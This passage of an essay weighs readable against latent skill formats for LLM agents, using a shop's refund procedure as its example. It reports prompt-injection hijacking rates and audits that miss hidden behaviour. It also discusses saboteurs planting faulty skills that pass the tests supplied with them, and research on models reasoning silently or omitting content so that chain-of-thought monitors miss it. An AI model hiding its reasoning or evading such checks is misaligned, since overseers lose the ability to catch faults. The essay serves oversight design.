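B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W, r is their narrow dimension (8 in the experiments), and α sets the strength of the skill. The agent can load an adapter for one task and remove it for the next.

On ALFWorld, adapters beat the same skills in text form by 21.4 percentage points in familiar settings and 13.4 in new ones, with about 64% fewer input tokens. They also gave some protection against injected instructions meant to hijack the agent, which cut its success rate from 52.9% to 8.6% with text skills and from 74.3% to 38.6% with adapters. Unlike an adapter, a text skill shares the prompt with any text an attacker inserts. This security benefit is probably the best argument against a complete ban.

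The same paper presents it as an advantage that adapters expose less of a skill as plain text. This appeals to companies that want to keep their procedures secret from competitors, but it also hides those procedures from reviewers.

*LatentSkill* nonetheless describes its skills as knowledge that people can inspect. The evidence is that adapters for similar jobs have similar weights, with separate clusters for household, search, code, finance and writing skills. A reviewer might use these clusters to discover that a file labelled "refunds" holds a writing skill. They couldn't use them to check whether a refund skill verifies the currency, since two refund skills that differ by one sentence would presumably have almost the same weights. Nobody in the study tried to predict an agent's behaviour from its adapter.

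The paper has better evidence that people can adjust a skill by changing the adapter's strength, α. In familiar settings, success rose from 43.6% with α at 0 to 74.3% at 0.6, then fell to 22.9% at 1.2. Reviewers therefore also have to check the strength setting, because a company that approves an adapter at one strength knows little about how it behaves at another.

### Allowing latent skills that pass an audit

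A company could allow latent skills but require each one to pass an audit. The case for this is that people care about what a procedure does, and an auditor can test a latent skill more easily than a whole model by comparing runs with and without it. If something goes wrong, the company can remove the skill and keep the model.

Current audits aren't good enough to rely on this heavily. In AuditBench, even the most successful method often missed the hidden behavior. A latent skill that passed an audit of this quality could easily still contain a fault. SoftSkill and LatentSkill measured how well their skills worked, but didn't test whether an auditor would notice planted faults. Somebody ought to run that experiment before a company relies on such audits for payments.

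### Who would write the readable skills

If companies had to keep skills in readable form, somebody would have to write them. Companies could comply fairly easily if agents could write good skills for themselves, but two benchmarks from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether they can.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, gave agents 87 tasks with and without skills that human contributors had selected. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software. For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills and attempt each task with only those. Their pass rates were lower than with no skills, by 8.1 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 with GPT-5.5 and 11.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which Jiang and colleagues describe, the average loss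 was 1.3 points.

Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, got a more encouraging result with AFTER, a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks. They tested 13 models with no skill, with a handcrafted skill and with a skill written by a language model. Their main table covers the four job roles in which skills mattered most, which gives 52 comparisons between handcrafted and generated skills. The generated skill did better in 37, the handcrafted skill in 13, and 2 were ties.

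Differences between the studies help reconcile their results. Li and colleagues found three problems: agents never opened some of the skills they had written, writing skills took effort away from the task, and some skills presented errors as fact. Only the third problem could arise in AFTER, where a language model wrote the skills beforehand and the researchers put the right one straight into the prompt. AFTER also called each model once, without tools, which is very different from how an agent works. Its handcrafted skills were also easier to beat, because skills improved results there by only 2.8 points on average.

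An agent can therefore probably draft a usable skill if someone else matches it to the right task, but a company can't assume that agents will manage their own skill libraries well. Neither benchmark tested whether people would notice mistakes in the skills. A reviewer in a hurry may well believe instructions that are readable and confident but wrong.

Rewriting a skill can also cause problems for people who use it differently. Belikova and colleagues found that one round of revision by an AI model improved results by 3.7 to 6.7 points overall. But when they developed a PDF-handling skill around the tasks of either project managers or data scientists, it got better at those tasks and 4.8 to 7.5 points worse at the other group's. If a shop's agent revised the refund skill to suit its US branch, the change would need a separate review for the Kuwaiti branch.

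SkillsBench found that focused skills with at most three modules worked better than large collections. A limit on length might therefore make skills both easier for reviewers to read and more useful.

### The model that reads the skill

The main objection to requiring readable skills is that the rule leaves the model's weights, the largest collection of unread numbers, unchanged. Suppose the shop's SKILL.md file contained only the sentence "Handle refund requests fairly." Anybody could read it, but the real procedure would be in the weights, just as it would be with a latent skill. A rule about form might even encourage authors to write like this, because a vague sentence gives a reviewer little to object to.

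One argument for readable skills is that a company usually runs hundreds of skills on one model, so the work of studying that model applies to all of them, while every latent skill adds another file that nobody can read. I think this argument is good but incomplete, because studying the model in general doesn't show what it will do with a particular vague sentence. Readable text limits the model only if it is specific enough to rule out bad interpretations. Code limits it more. If a refund limit is written into the refund function, the payment software calls that function itself, and the agent has no other way to pay, the model can't reinterpret the limit.

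Overseers might also be able to watch the model interpret its instructions in real time. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought. If the refund agent wrote "90 is less than 100, so I can approve this", a person or another model could stop the payment. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that this is a valuable but fragile opportunity, and that some misbehavior would still go unnoticed. They recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, but didn't call for a ban on other designs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

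The prospects have worsened since then. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better pretraining helps models reason without writing anything down, and that later training can give them more control over what they write. The researchers called these imperfect measures but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

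In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported a similar trend in the institute's own tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that models can now solve much harder problems without showing their work. They are also better at leaving out certain content when researchers tell them to, though this is still difficult over very long stretches of reasoning. The tests don't establish how often models leave content out without being told.

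These findings weaken the idea that readable skills and readable reasoning are together enough for oversight. But a company that finds its model harder to monitor has more reason to want the rest of the system in a form it can check, so the findings don't strengthen the case for latent skills.

The only cost of keeping reasoning readable may sometimes be money. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes replacing a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be equally capable and easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power overall. A shop with a few hundred refund requests a day might be willing to pay for the extra computing.

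People disagree about how firm a commitment to readable reasoning should be. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) maintain in *Suspicious Minds* that AI shouldn't become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats monitorability as one consideration among many. It notes, for example, that training a model on the quality of its written reasoning might make the model safer but the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

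### What the law prescribes

No general AI law seems to require companies to store an agent's procedures in a particular form. The EU's AI Act comes closest, for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. It requires these systems to keep logs, allow human oversight, and be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output. A provider may meet these requirements with prose, code or weights, because they specify what people must be able to do with a system. They probably wouldn't apply to a shop's refund agent, which is unlikely to count as high-risk.

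European data protection law is stricter in some cases. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that such a customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the decision, and that handing over a complex formula or algorithm isn't enough. So a company can't meet this duty just by storing its procedure as code, even though a programmer could read it.

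US lenders similarly must give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, whatever kind of model they use. Rules like these make opaque forms riskier to use without banning them. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on leading developers, and wants to help establish good practice that could later inform technical standards.

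### Rules that restrict only part of an agent

A company could set rules that fall between banning a form and allowing it everywhere, and the refund example shows what each rule would catch.

One rule would require authors to declare a skill's side effects, meaning everything the skill may change or send outside the agent. Software that the agent can't alter then blocks any other action. This works for prose, code and latent skills alike, because the software checks only a skill's actions, not the procedure behind them. For example, it would stop a refund skill from sending customers' details to an outside server if its author hadn't declared that.

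Whether the rule would stop the payment of 90 dinars depends on the declaration. "May pay refunds" would let it through, but "May pay refunds worth up to 100 US dollars" would block it, even if the skill had approved it, because 90 dinars is worth more than that. An author could forget the currency here too, but somebody is more likely to notice, because payment software needs the currency to send the money. The rule wouldn't stop a saboteur's skill from approving fraudulent refunds of $90, since those are within the declared limit.

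A company could also require a restricted language for risky actions such as payments and deletions. The shop's rule might look like this:

```
approve if amount < 100 USD
otherwise send to staff
```

Suppose this language doesn't allow rules to compare money with a plain number. If an author writes `amount < 100`, the checker rejects the rule before it runs. If the language also prevents comparisons between different currencies, a request in dinars goes to a member of staff. These restrictions catch the fault even when neither the author nor the reviewer has thought of dinars, although the language's designer had to think of currencies once.

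The agent can still use a language model to read the customer's email and fill in the amount and currency. If the model mistakes dinars for dollars, the program will apply the rule correctly but to the wrong currency. A restricted language also suits only decisions that somebody can state precisely.

A registry could require tests for prose skills, each with a request and the expected decision. The company would run them on its own model and repeat them whenever the model changed. Each test needs many runs, because even if the model refuses a 90-dinar request in all 20 runs, its true approval rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 1% takes about 300 runs with no approvals.

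Whoever wrote the refund rule might supply only tests in dollars, so the registry could require tests that vary each field of a request, including the currency. It should also keep some tests secret, because a saboteur can make a skill pass any test that comes with it.

The last rule would allow latent skills but require authors to keep the text they made the skills from. Tao and colleagues suggest this themselves, but say the text shouldn't count as a complete explanation of what the vectors do. A reviewer of the refund skill could read "approve refunds under $100" and notice that it doesn't mention other currencies. But training on two years of dollar refunds could have changed the skill in ways the text doesn't show.

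The text would be more useful if reviewers could check that the latent skill was derived from it. With LatentSkill, a reviewer with the same compiler could in principle recompile the text and compare the adapters. A match would show that the adapter came from the text, provided nobody had tampered with the compiler. With SoftSkill, the reviewer would also need the training examples and settings.

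A company could also run the text version and the latent version on the same requests and have a person review any they decide differently. This might reveal that training had changed how the agent handles dinars, but only if some of the requests were in dinars. If both versions approved the dinar requests, the comparison would show no problem.
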